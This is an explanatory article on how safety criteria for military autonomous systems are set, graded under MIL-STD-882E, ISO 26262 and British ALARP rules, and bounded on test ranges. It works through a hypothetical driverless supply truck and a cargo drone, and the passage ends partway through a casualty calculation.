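# Civilian safety criteria in military AI testing: how limits are set and when they may be relaxed

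## What a safety criterion is and how military autonomous systems are tested

A safety criterion is a stated limit or condition that a system, or a test of it, must meet to count as safe enough. Armed forces test autonomous vehicles, aircraft, boats and weapons under such criteria, many of which come from civilian engineering. Civilian engineers mostly write their criteria for machines that nobody is trying to destroy. In combat, an enemy may try to destroy them, but armies do much of their testing in conditions close to civilian ones. Somebody therefore has to decide which criteria apply in a test, which still apply in combat, and who may change them.

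In a hypothetical case, an army buys a self-driving truck to carry water and ammunition from a depot to units near the front. Nobody rides in the cab, and the truck must stop for any person in its path. Hardly anyone would object to that rule on a public road. It seems just as sound on a test range, where the people most likely to step in front of the truck are the engineers working on it. It looks worse in an ambush, because an enemy who knows the rule can halt a convoy by putting one man in the road. But the person might also be a farmer, a child or a soldier from the truck's own side, and the cameras may not be good enough to show which. The army has to decide whether the rule should hold in all three places.

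The US Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since September 2025) treats a system as autonomous, roughly, if it has been delegated a task and does it without outside control. This definition comes from the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams. Artificial intelligence, the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, is one way to achieve autonomy. The guidebook gives the example of a driverless ground vehicle. A vision component that learned from examples processes the camera images, a route planner may run on hand-written rules, and another component combines their outputs to control the brakes and steering. The vehicle could be autonomous without any machine learning. It could also be autonomous only part of the time, driving itself on clear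 roads but pulling over at a construction site so that a remote operator can steer it through.

Testers can score a vision component on its own by measuring how often it detects a person in a photograph. They have to test the whole vehicle as well, because whether an autonomous truck stops for a person also depends on its brakes, its load, mud on the lens and the software that connects the vision component to the brakes.

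### Hazards, mishaps and criteria

A hazard is a condition that could lead to unintended harm, and a mishap is an event that causes such harm. If the truck's camera misses people in dark coats at dusk, that is a hazard, even if the truck runs for years without a mishap. The US Department of Defense's standard for system safety is MIL-STD-882E. According to SEBoK's *System Safety*, an entry in an online reference work on systems engineering, the standard counts any condition, actual or possible, as a hazard if it might bring about an "unplanned event" that kills or injures people or damages property or the environment.

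The word "unplanned" matters because armed forces also do harm on purpose. When a shell destroys its target, the damage is intended and therefore not a mishap. In the standard's foreword, the Department of Defense accordingly commits itself to protecting people from *accidental* death and injury while it carries out its mission.

Autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, make it harder to separate intended effects from mishaps. The same sensors and software that guide a weapon to a tank can also guide it to a bus by mistake. American policy on these weapons therefore aims to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful.

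The supply truck is a simpler case because it isn't meant to hurt anyone. Unless a commander deliberately uses it as a weapon, any person it runs over is the victim of a mishap, whether in an ambush or on a high street. If the army relaxed the stopping rule for combat, those deaths would still be unintended, but the army would be accepting a higher risk of them in exchange for something else, such as getting a convoy through.

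A safety criterion is easy to confuse with a performance requirement, which sets how well the system must do its job, and with an operating envelope, the range of conditions within which testers have shown that the system behaves acceptably. Some invented figures help to separate them. Suppose the truck has to cover 80 kilometres in two hours, an average of 40 km/h. That is a performance requirement. The safety criterion is that it must come to rest before it reaches a person in its path. Its stopping distance is

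d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay between detecting the person and braking, and a the deceleration. At 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared on a dry track, the truck needs about 18 metres. If its sensors detect people at 25 metres, it meets the criterion. On wet clay it might brake only half as hard. It then needs about 30 metres, and it fails.

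The criterion is the same on both surfaces, but the operating envelope is smaller on wet clay, where the truck can stop within 25 metres only at 36 km/h or less. At that speed it will miss its delivery time, so the army must choose between accepting a late delivery, fitting a better sensor and weakening the criterion.

In practice, safety and performance criteria overlap. A contract can list a stopping distance next to a payload, and under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational testing, safety is part of "operational suitability", along with reliability, transportability and training needs, among other things. The criteria differ in what happens after a failure. If a truck is slower than required, the army may decide to buy it anyway. If it fails the stopping requirement, someone has to remove the hazard, restrict the conditions in which the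 truck may operate, obtain a waiver (case-by-case permission not to meet the requirement) or get a named authority to formally accept the residual risk, meaning the risk of mishaps that remains after all chosen precautions. Officials commonly grade that risk on a matrix of severity against probability.

A good criterion for an autonomous system is hard to write. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. They might write that the arm shall not contact objects and also that it shall grasp the tool, which is an object. Or they might list the objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that might turn up. The phrase "any person in its path" has a similar problem, because it includes a soldier who walks backwards in front of the truck to guide it into a loading bay. The guidebook says that a behaviour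 desirable in one set of circumstances is often undesirable in another, so whoever writes the requirement has to specify the circumstances as well as the action. By that reasoning, the original rule should have stated whether it applied in an ambush.

### Developmental tests, operational tests and experiments

Test and evaluation is the planned gathering and judging of evidence about what a system does. Developmental tests come early and help engineers find faults and check the design against its specification. Manufacturers and government teams each run some of these tests. In the US Air Force, the Air Force Test Center does much of the work. It dates from 1951, and an unacceptable rate of aircraft mishaps was one reason for founding it, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). For the truck, engineers might pull a dummy across the track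 at different speeds, in different light and on different surfaces. They use the results to decide what to redesign, and the programme's managers decide whether the truck is ready for the next stage.

An operational test determines whether typical users can do the mission with the system under realistic conditions. Each American military department has an independent agency for this, which reports directly to the head of the service. The manufacturer's staff may take part only as far as they would in real operations. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, the test must reproduce realistic combat conditions, with representative physical and electronic threats. Testers should also reproduce "constrained" environments, where domestic or international rules limit the airspace or radio spectrum open to the military. For a major programme, an initial operational test must inform the decision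 to start full-rate production. Smaller assessments can support an earlier decision to field a limited version, but they cannot replace the full test.

In the truck's operational test, soldiers from a transport company might send out a convoy at night, under jamming, while other soldiers play attackers and villagers. The stopping rule is one of the things the testers want to evaluate, but it also protects the role-players. If the testers switch it off to see how the convoy would fare in an ambush, they need another way to keep the people in the road safe.

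The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds further matters to evaluate for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. These include whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. They also include system safety, which the manual describes as minimising accidents, mistakes or misuse that could cause unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems". That phrase is only an example, but it omits bystanders, whom a stopping rule mainly exists to protect. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, so it would not cover a truck that had learned to drive that way. The Department deferred both until test procedures for them mature.

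In its guidebook, the Department of Defense describes field experiments as a process of discovery that doesn't aim to certify anything. Requirements may be fluid or absent, and success criteria may change during the experiment. Testers, developers and military users work together on the experiments, and decision-makers use the results to judge what to develop, buy or deploy next. For example, a unit might borrow three trucks for a week to find out whether infantry want them. If the trucks hit nobody that week, that is only weak evidence that they meet the stopping rule, because nobody designed the experiment to challenge it.

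The Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two separate phases, developmental and operational. A system that fails its operational test returns to developmental testing, and one that passes can be fielded. The National Academies committee judged that this approach had worked well for most weapon systems over some seventy years but fails for AI. A model in the field will certainly encounter conditions that were missing from its training data. Engineers must then retrain it and test the new version under both old and new conditions. A truck that stopped for every dummy in March may be running different software in June, in which case the March results are evidence only about the earlier version. The Department of Defense also expects testing to continue after fielding, partly because many of the most serious failures are very rare.

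### What changes without a driver

Safety is hard to prove for any machine because the tester has to show that hazards are absent. Even if an autonomous truck stops for all 3,000 people it encounters in testing, under conditions that match its later use, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than about once in a thousand encounters.

Autonomy removes the human driver, an additional safeguard that is independent of the machine. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, this shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. The design also has to incorporate the caution that drivers acquire over years of training and experience, which the Department calls a massive and complicated undertaking. The Department adds that testing may often have to begin before anyone fully understands the system's risks.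 Participants in a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems ranked safety as the most critical challenge. The Department acknowledges, however, that accidents with its systems kill several people every year even with highly trained operators.

The shift of responsibility also explains why the ambush has become an engineering problem. A soldier at the wheel knows to stop for people without a manual that lists every exception. Under fire, the soldier decides in a second whether to brake, swerve or accelerate, and may have to answer for that decision later. For a driverless truck, someone has to build in any exception to stopping for people beforehand, without having seen the road. The guidebook notes that operating concepts traditionally leave many assumptions unstated because people can infer them, but that designers and testers of autonomous systems need those assumptions in writing.

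Testers who do not yet know how the truck fails cannot rely on it to protect them. They need distance, empty ground and a way to stop the truck from outside. They may also need run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides the untrusted controller when it is about to break a safety limit. The Department regards safety as harder to achieve when developers add such monitors late, or when they correct safety failures only after they occur, an approach called "fly-fix-fly".

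CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that the Department adapt its test safety policies to autonomous systems, partly because the risk to human life differs from that of crewed systems. Taking the driver out of a truck plainly removes the risk to the driver, but the difference is less obvious for people on the road, since an uncrewed truck can kill as many of them as a crewed one.

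### From road to range, and from range to battle

People first bring a civilian stopping rule into military testing and later apply it in battle, such as during an ambush. These two steps need separate arguments because different things change at each step.

Military testers fairly often borrow safety criteria from civilian road vehicles. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), an engineering paper, covers how to apply ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles, in a military setting. The reason for doing so is that MIL-STD-882E, the military standard, offers a general method for identifying and classifying hazards but little detail on how to mitigate a risk of a given grade. Even the guidebook's example vehicle has to obey traffic signals, give way and slow down in school zones. Such criteria rest on civilian assumptions, for instance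 that strangers may step into the road at any moment. That assumption may be too cautious on a range, where testers can close the ground. But the software may be far less mature than anything a manufacturer would sell, in which case a limit suited to a finished car may be too lax.

When a system moves from the test range to the battlefield, the purpose of each safety criterion needs checking. Some limits exist only for the test, such as a rule that keeps the truck 200 metres from the spectators' stand. The stopping rule protects people who will be present in both places, so the case for dropping it has to rest on how the enemy might exploit it. The military safety standard also applies beyond testing. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists the scope of the September 2023 version as design, development, test, production, use and disposal. The standard therefore still covers the truck's known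 hazards in combat, but its scope doesn't determine how much risk is worth taking there.

A Department of Defense guidebook for testers describes a case in which commanders want to use an autonomous system in an upcoming combat operation. The system has not been tested in some of the conditions they expect, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times, but deploying it immediately could save lives. The guidebook says only that the responsible decision may be unclear.

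## How civilian and military standards decide what risk is acceptable

Civilian and military engineers define risk in almost the same way, as the probability of some harm combined with its severity. They differ over who decides how much risk is acceptable and on what basis. Civilian standards base the decision on society's values. The main American military standard leaves it to a designated official, and British defence rules base it on whether a further precaution would cost far more than it is worth. The supply truck that must stop for anyone in its path could pass under one approach and fail under another. It can also get different grades under the same standard, depending on how an analyst counts.

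### Civilian standards and the values of society

ISO Guide 51 supplies the basic terms for people who write safety standards, and *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) compares its definitions with military ones. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, defines it as "absence of unreasonable risk". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

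Braun and colleagues describe a "translation gap" between moral concepts and the measurable limits engineers need for testing, such as a maximum number of deaths per million kilometres. A popular way to bridge this gap is to require a positive risk balance, meaning that the automated vehicle should cause less harm overall than human drivers do. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise both promoted this criterion. Koopman and Widen object that it is hard to find a fair baseline of human driving. Finding one would be even harder for a truck in an ambush, since an army would need to know how often human drivers under fire run people over.

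ISO 26262 also has a narrower scope than its definition of safety suggests. It covers physical injury to people but not damage to property, and it addresses only hazards caused by malfunctions, in which the vehicle departs from its design intent. A truck that hits a pedestrian because its brake controller crashed has malfunctioned. But if the camera misses a man in a dark coat at dusk because the training images included few such men, every part may be working as its designers intended. ISO 21448 covers this second failure as a "functional insufficiency" of either the specification or the technology. Particular conditions, here dusk and a dark coat, trigger the hazardous behaviour.

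A third civilian standard, UL 4600, is written for autonomous vehicles. It counts a vehicle as safe if the overall remaining risk is acceptable under its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. But the people who write the safety case also decide what "safe" means in it. The American road safety regulator can investigate and require a recall, but it usually acts when a vehicle fails a specific federal standard, and less often on a pattern of mishaps. Those federal standards mainly concern conventional vehicles. In practice, then, a manufacturer often makes the first judgement about what society will tolerate, so the civilian approach is closer to the military one than it appears from the definitions.

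### The American military standard

The US Department of Defense has a stricter written definition of safety than any of these bodies. MIL-STD-882E defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. No working truck could meet that definition, and the one that matters in practice is "acceptable risk", meaning whatever risk the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The discipline of system safety aims for acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". The standard's basic definitions therefore include the military benefit of taking a risk but not the values of society.

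For the two highest grades of risk, a representative of the users must formally agree, in addition to whoever signs for the risk (covered in a later section). In a test, this representative comes from the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment at risk. A bystander, such as a farmer who might walk in front of the truck, has no such representative.

The edition in force appears to be MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, which GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists as active and most current. The Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which runs wind tunnels and engine test cells, still applied it in a rule dated 1 May 2026. A successor has been under discussion for years. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would draft a revision F in increments if the responsible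 council approved. The two officials gave no publication date. On its web page *System Safety Engineering*, the Department of Defense names autonomy, AI and the growing volume of software as reasons to develop the discipline further.

Change 1, dated September 2023, was meant to bring civilian harm into the standard. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists what it added: a commitment in the foreword to mitigating the risk of civilian harm, a definition of such harm, and a place for it among the requirements that a programme must identify and write into its specifications. The Department's action plan had asked for reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. The new definition covers civilian deaths that result from military operations during hostilities, whether or not they are accidental, so it includes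 a bystander killed by a weapon that worked perfectly. The listed changes don't alter the definition of a mishap or the method for grading risk, so the 2012 text still describes how the grading works.

The same working group had first looked for a civilian replacement, because federal law requires agencies to use non-government standards where that is lawful and practical. It identified 31 candidates, judged only one viable enough to evaluate in detail, and rejected it in December 2022. That industry standard, GEIA-STD-0010, had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before exposing people to known hazards. The group had listed both a compatible matrix and formal risk acceptance as essential, so it objected to how the standard determined what risk was acceptable as well as to technical details.

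### Grading the truck under MIL-STD-882E

A programme that follows the standard documents its approach, identifies hazards, and assesses the risk of each by combining one of four severity categories with a probability level. It then identifies precautions, applies them, verifies that they work, obtains formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and monitors the system for changes until it is scrapped.

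The worst severity category, Catastrophic, covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage and losses of $10 million or more. A single death, thirty deaths and the wreck of an unoccupied $10 million vehicle therefore all fall in the same category. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may hospitalize at least three people, and losses from $1 million. Marginal covers injuries that cause at least one lost working day and losses from $100,000, and Negligible covers the rest.

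Probability levels come with verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for Remote. An appendix adds example figures. With those figures, the matrix looks like this:

| Probability of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
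| Occasional: 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: one in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A truck that fails to stop for a person can kill, so the severity is Catastrophic. The risk can therefore be graded no lower than Medium unless the hazard's probability level is Eliminated. That level requires engineers to remove the hazard altogether, which training and warnings cannot do.

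The probability is harder to settle because it depends on the unit of exposure. Suppose, using invented figures, that trucks of this type kill one person every two million kilometres, and that each truck covers 20,000 kilometres a year for fifteen years. The rate per kilometre is 0.0000005, which is Improbable, so the risk is Medium. The rate per year of service is 0.01, which is Probable, so the risk is High. The rate over a truck's whole life is 0.15, which the example figures class as Frequent. But Frequent is described as "likely to occur often in the life of an item", and any one truck will most likely never kill anyone. Going by the descriptions alone, Remote fits better, and the risk is Serious. A fleet of 200 such trucks would be expected to kill 30 people over its service life.

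None of these calculations is wrong. The standard allows the appendix's denominator to be miles driven, years of service, the life of one item or another measure, but the programme must document its numerical definitions. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) also requires analysts to state an exposure period, on the grounds that a hazard's probability means nothing without one.

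Testing rarely provides enough evidence to place a hazard in the lower probability levels. If every failure killed someone, the truck's 3,000 encounters without a failure would barely qualify the hazard as Remote when probability is measured per encounter. The upper limit on the failure rate is inversely proportional to the number of failure-free encounters. To show by testing alone that the hazard was Improbable, the army would therefore need about three million such encounters, all with the same software.

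If the risk is too high, the standard lists ways to reduce it in order of preference. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard through design, then change the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe, then add protective devices, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For the truck, this might mean choosing a route closed to people on foot, lowering the top speed, adding a separate emergency brake, fitting a horn, and telling soldiers to stay off the track. Some of these precautions would be impractical in battle, because a horn can give away a convoy's position and an army can't train the villagers along a road it has just reached.

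Credit for human intervention is also limited. The Arnold complex puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications at between 0.001 and 0.1, so a precaution that depends on a person can lower a mishap's probability rating no further than Occasional. Under that rule, if the truck's main safeguard were a safety operator with a stop button, the risk would still be High on the standard's matrix.

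Organisations may also change the matrix if they obtain formal approval. The Arnold complex grades risk as High, Medium or Low, and its Low covers everything the standard grades Medium or Low. Its Low can therefore include a hazard that could kill someone, if the death is improbable enough. Anyone who compares two programmes by their risk labels needs to know which matrix each used.

The standard also treats risk as specific to an event and a configuration, so a programme may need separate assessments and acceptances for developmental tests, operational tests, demonstrations and fielding. An official could reasonably accept the truck's risk on an empty range but refuse it on a public road. The standard's scope includes use, but the events it lists as typical do not include a particular combat operation. An acceptance at fielding may therefore have to cover ambushes that nobody considered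 when assessing the risk.

### How much scrutiny the software needs

According to MIL-STD-882E, engineers can hardly determine how likely a single software function is to fail, and they cannot rely on past records to do so. Instead of probability, analysts combine severity with the degree of control the software has over dangerous hardware. This gives a criticality index, which determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. A low index means that more is needed, but does not by itself mean that the software is dangerous.

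There are five categories of control. Software is "autonomous" if it controls potentially dangerous hardware and nothing else can detect a problem and intervene in time. It is "semi-autonomous" if independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. It is "redundant fault tolerant" if another controller has to complete its command and each hazardous condition has redundant, independent safeguards. "Influential" software only informs an operator's decisions, and the last category is for software with no bearing on safety. "Autonomous" software in this sense doesn't have to use AI. A simple timer that ignites a rocket motor would qualify if nobody could stop it.

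The truck's driving software is autonomous in this sense, and a failure could kill someone, so its index is 1. The programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety-specific testing. If engineers add an independent radar that can apply the brakes, the driving software becomes semi-autonomous, but its index remains 1 because the severity is still Catastrophic. The index would rise to 2, which does not require code analysis, only if the truck had the safeguards of the redundant category. An emergency brake may therefore make the truck much safer without reducing the analysis and testing required for the main software.

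The required code analysis is poorly suited to a vision component that learned from examples, because its behaviour depends mostly on numerical values set in training. An engineer can read every line of the program without learning whether the component will recognise a man in a dark coat, so the assessment has to rely more on the in-depth testing. If the programme skips any of the work required at index 1, it must record the contribution to system risk as High. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk.

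### The same hazard under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 combines three ratings. Severity runs from S0 to S3, where S3 covers life-threatening and fatal injuries. Exposure, from E0 to E4, reflects how much of its operating time the vehicle spends in situations where the failure would matter. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects how likely the driver or other people involved are to avoid the harm. Together, the ratings determine whether ordinary quality management is enough or an integrity level from A to D applies, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

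Illustrative ratings for the failure to stop could run as follows:

| Setting | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town street, attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Town street, no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Closed range, no driver, people seldom on the track | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |
| Ambush, no driver | S3 | E1 to E4 | C3 | A to D |

Removing the driver raises the level from C to D, even on the same street with the same software. Koopman and Widen note that controllability may be a problem for uncrewed vehicles. An analyst can assume the worst rating, C3, for every hazard, but the rating then no longer separates hazards that people could have managed from those they couldn't. A remote operator might justify a better rating than C3 while the radio link works, but at 40 km/h the truck travels 11 metres for every second of delay, and an enemy may jam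 the link.

Exposure fails for a different reason. On a town street, people step into the road for their own purposes, and how often they do so has little to do with the truck's stopping rule. In an ambush, the enemy can put someone in the road *because* the truck will stop, so a thousand journeys without incident are weak evidence about the next one. The closed range's level of B reflects empty ground and would be wrong for a village. A developer who used that level there would have done too little work on the software.

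Civilian standards have also tended to rely partly on people to keep a vehicle within its intended conditions, which ISO 21448 calls the operational design domain. A pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather, and a driver can refuse to set out in thick fog. An autonomous vehicle has to enforce these limits itself, and Koopman and Widen argue that it also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces it outside them with little warning. An enemy would try to cause such events, for example with smoke or a jammer.

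Stopping can create risks of its own, even for robotaxis in peacetime. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, including some in which the vehicles had immobilised themselves to avoid a crash. Nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents harmed a person, but they delayed or distracted people dealing with emergencies. In another case, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom a different car had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person underneath. A rule that a truck must stop before it reaches anyone would also need a clause on when it may move again.

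Military engineers can still use much of the road standard. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* deals with using its safety measures and analyses, but only for electrical and electronic systems, which are the subject of the road standard, while the military standard covers a wider range of hazards. The paper finds no direct alignment between the two sets of risk levels. This is to be expected because an ISO 26262 level determines how carefully to develop a function, whereas the grade in the military matrix describes the risk of a mishap. The military software index is more similar to the ISO 26262 level, as it also translates a hazard into an amount of work. An engineer could sensibly use the measures for level D to help meet the requirements of index 1, but reaching level D would not show that the truck's risk was Medium.

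### The British test

In British defence, a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Part 1 of the Ministry of Defence's standard *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Def Stan 00-56) starts from the duty of care that UK law places on all employers. The ministry's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* applies the ALARP requirements to all defence activities.

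Under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation*, a project first compares each risk with tolerability criteria. A broadly acceptable risk can pass, but a tolerable one must also be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), or the project has to reduce it further. Under guidance based on Issue 4, an earlier edition of the standard, the Ministry treats a risk as ALARP when the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate to the benefit", and it counts "the loss of defence capability" as a cost.

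The test amounts to an inequality. A project may leave out a precaution if

C + L > kB

where C is its cost in money, L the value of the military capability it would sacrifice, B the safety benefit, and k a factor well above 1 that stands for "grossly". Suppose that a braking radar costs £150,000 per truck, that its benefit is worth £100,000, and that k is 3. The threshold is £300,000, so the army has to fit the radar even though it costs more than the benefit. But a radar also emits signals that an enemy can detect. If the ministry values that loss of capability in war at £200,000, the total cost is £350,000, and the army may leave the radar off.

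The same test can therefore require a precaution in an exercise but not in battle. The figures are invented, however, and the definition gives neither k nor a value for lost capability. In older guidance, the Ministry of Defence kept for itself the decisions on what safety risks it could tolerate in different circumstances and how to balance them against military benefits. The organisation that estimates L therefore also gains from a larger L. The general definition in the Ministry of Defence's *Management of health and safety in defence master glossary* keeps gross disproportion but doesn't mention capability.

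### Unintended harm, intended harm and outside threats

The matrix covers harm to people whom a truck might run over, but has no separate entry for harm to soldiers who run out of ammunition because the truck stopped. Braun and colleagues propose a way to assess both together by distinguishing three risks: unintended harm by the system, harm the system is meant to cause, and harm from the external threat it exists to counter.

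Braun and colleagues use the example of a ground-based air defence battery that protects a civilian area with missiles. Unintended harm includes an accidental launch, a missile that misses and hits the ground, and debris from a successful interception. Engineers should reduce these risks much as they would in a civilian system. The intended harm is the destruction of the incoming target. A strict reading of the civilian definitions would require engineers to reduce this harm too, which would leave the battery without a purpose. Braun and colleagues therefore leave intended harm to military decisions and the law of armed conflict. The external threat is the incoming attack. The battery can lower that risk, but it may also become a target or contribute to an escalation.

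Braun and colleagues judge the missile battery by comparing deploying it with not deploying it. Without the battery, the attack goes undefended, but nobody faces falling debris or an accidental launch, though accidents in storage and transport remain possible. This comparison helps explain why tolerance for risk changes with circumstances. Braun and colleagues suspect that the public would barely tolerate an accidental launch in peacetime, but that a perceived threat might change that dramatically. Development can take decades, so designers can't wait to see which situation they will face. Weight and space are also limited, so a heavier safety device may leave less room for the components that make the missile effective.

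The weak point is the estimate of the threat, which Braun and colleagues acknowledge is extremely hard to calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that an undefended attack would kill 41 people and a defended one 9, and that accidents with the battery kill one person every ten years. The battery saves 32 lives per attack, so it saves lives on balance if attacks come more often than once in about 320 years. An analyst who expects one attack in 50 years will conclude that the city should deploy it, while one who expects one in 1,000 years will conclude that it shouldn't, and their disagreement can't be settled with engineering data. The battery may also change the threat itself, by deterring attacks or encouraging an arms race, which makes the estimate even harder.

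People can also disagree about who causes a risk. Civilian safety engineering takes the road as given and holds a new vehicle's developers responsible for the risk it adds. Responsibility is harder to assign when there is an attacker. Without the attacker there would be no interception and no debris, which suggests that the attacker causes the debris risk. But the designers choose the missile and its warhead, so they partly control how much debris falls and where. Braun and colleagues accept that stakeholders will assign the cause differently and that the dispute can become political. Their idea of controllability, meaning that a design choice could change the level of risk, seems a more useful guide than cause. If an ambushed truck runs over a farmer, the enemy created the emergency, but the army is still responsible for the truck's speed, sensors and stopping rule because it chose them.

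### Whose risk goes down

A system can reduce harm overall and still behave unacceptably towards some people or in some conditions. Koopman and Widen call this "risk subsidy", because some people in effect bear more risk so that others can be safer, and they list it among the reasons why a net reduction in harm is not enough for autonomous vehicles. Their review of robotaxi incidents includes a possible example that a citywide average would not show. Of the 74 incidents that the San Francisco fire department reported, 11 occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district with heavy demand for emergency services.

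Braun and colleagues reply that their comparison does not involve a subsidy, if that means unfairly redistributing risk across scenarios or groups. They weigh the benefit of an interception against its collateral damage within the same scenario, instead of letting safe performance in one scenario offset dangerous behaviour in another. This rules out some bad arguments, such as the army excusing a truck that runs people over in fog because it drives safely in sunshine.

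But the battery can still affect people in the same scenario very differently. Suppose that 40 of the 41 deaths in the undefended attack occur in the city centre and one in a suburb. With the battery, five people die in the centre and four in the suburb, where the debris falls. The total drops from 41 to 9, but deaths in the suburb quadruple. Keeping the calculation within a single attack doesn't remove that transfer of risk, so the reply also needs an argument that the transfer is fair. Planners might be able to move the battery so that debris falls on open ground, or they might argue that the suburb benefits from the centre's survival. Either way, they would have to report deaths in the two districts separately before anyone could judge whether the outcome was fair.

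The same problem is clearer with the truck. If the army lets it drive on through an ambush, the soldiers waiting for ammunition are safer, but a farmer on the road is in more danger. Combining these effects into a single total for the scenario would hide the fact that the farmer gets none of the benefit.

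## How the boundary of a live test is drawn

On a test range, the army can protect the farmer by closing the road before the truck moves. The closure protects people even if the truck drives unsafely. It is part of the test boundary, which is the full set of limits on where, when, how and near whom testers may run a system, and the conditions for stopping. Boundaries are harder to draw for systems that can fly off the range, and American test ranges have detailed criteria for those.

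The Range Commanders Council, through which American military test ranges agree on common standards, publishes separate risk limits for missiles and drones. Its *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), or RCC 321-23, covers rockets, artillery, missile intercepts and space launches. It replaced the 2020 edition, RCC 321-20. The council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) covers experimental drones. Neither set of limits covers ground vehicles, so suppose the army also wants a cargo drone to fly ammunition to units the truck can't reach. The drone is three metres long with a five-metre wingspan, and all its figures are invented.

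### From a test plan to permission

The drone's team starts with a hazard analysis. It has to identify how the drone could fail, including single faults that would bring it down, software errors and operating mistakes, and then grade each hazard by severity and probability. If the test moves to another range, the team must reassess the grades, because a crash on a fuel depot is worse than one in a desert.

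Safety features need the same scrutiny. Many drones, for example, fly home automatically when they lose their radio link. The *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement*, which accompanies an earlier edition of the drone criteria, includes review questions on whether the route home from any point in the flight plan crosses populated areas, what prevents an operator from entering the wrong home position, and what the drone does if someone jams satellite navigation.

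The team then chooses a site. The Range Commanders Council wants ranges to aim for complete containment, so that no hazard reaches people outside the controlled area even when a flight goes wrong. A range commander may authorise a test on the basis of a calculated risk only if the team can't carry out the mission with complete containment. The drone's route should also avoid towns, schools and hospitals, as well as property such as ammunition stores, where a crash could trigger a worse accident. Avoiding these places matters most during take-off, landing and unusual manoeuvres.

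The range then sets exclusion zones. For an unproven drone, it may reserve a block of airspace for aircraft taking part in the test, since the drone may be unable to see and avoid anyone else. For a missile test, it can set the edge of the zone by probability, keeping uninvolved aircraft out of any airspace where the chance that debris hits an aircraft and causes a casualty exceeds one in a million. The corresponding threshold for warning ships is one in 100,000.

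In the safety review, the range compares the remaining risk with its criteria. If the risk is too high, the team can try again after refining the assumptions and analysis, changing the planned mission, tightening the safety limits or modifying the system. The Range Commanders Council set out these options in a supplement to its 2020 edition. Refining the analysis doesn't make anyone safer, but it can be legitimate because early estimates deliberately overstate the risk. A reviewer should still check that the new assumptions are better supported by evidence and weren't chosen just to get under the limit.

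The range commander, or an official acting for them, makes the final decision. They should see the residual risk, the main assumptions, the size of the uncertainties and the consequences if the system for ending the flight fails. Permission also covers the mission rules, which determine when the flight may start and continue. The council's criteria are advisory until a range adopts them, and federal law, state law and agreements with local governments take precedence over them. A commander can accept a risk above the limits through a documented waiver.

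### The casualty calculation

If the range can't contain the drone, the central calculation is

E = P × A × D

where E is the expected number of casualties, P the probability of a failure that leads to a crash, A the casualty area and D the population density. The ranges count a serious injury or a death as a casualty. A fuller version of the formula adjusts for people under shelter and for the chance that a hit is fatal. Cautious analysts often set both factors to 1, which treats everyone as exposed and every hit as fatal.

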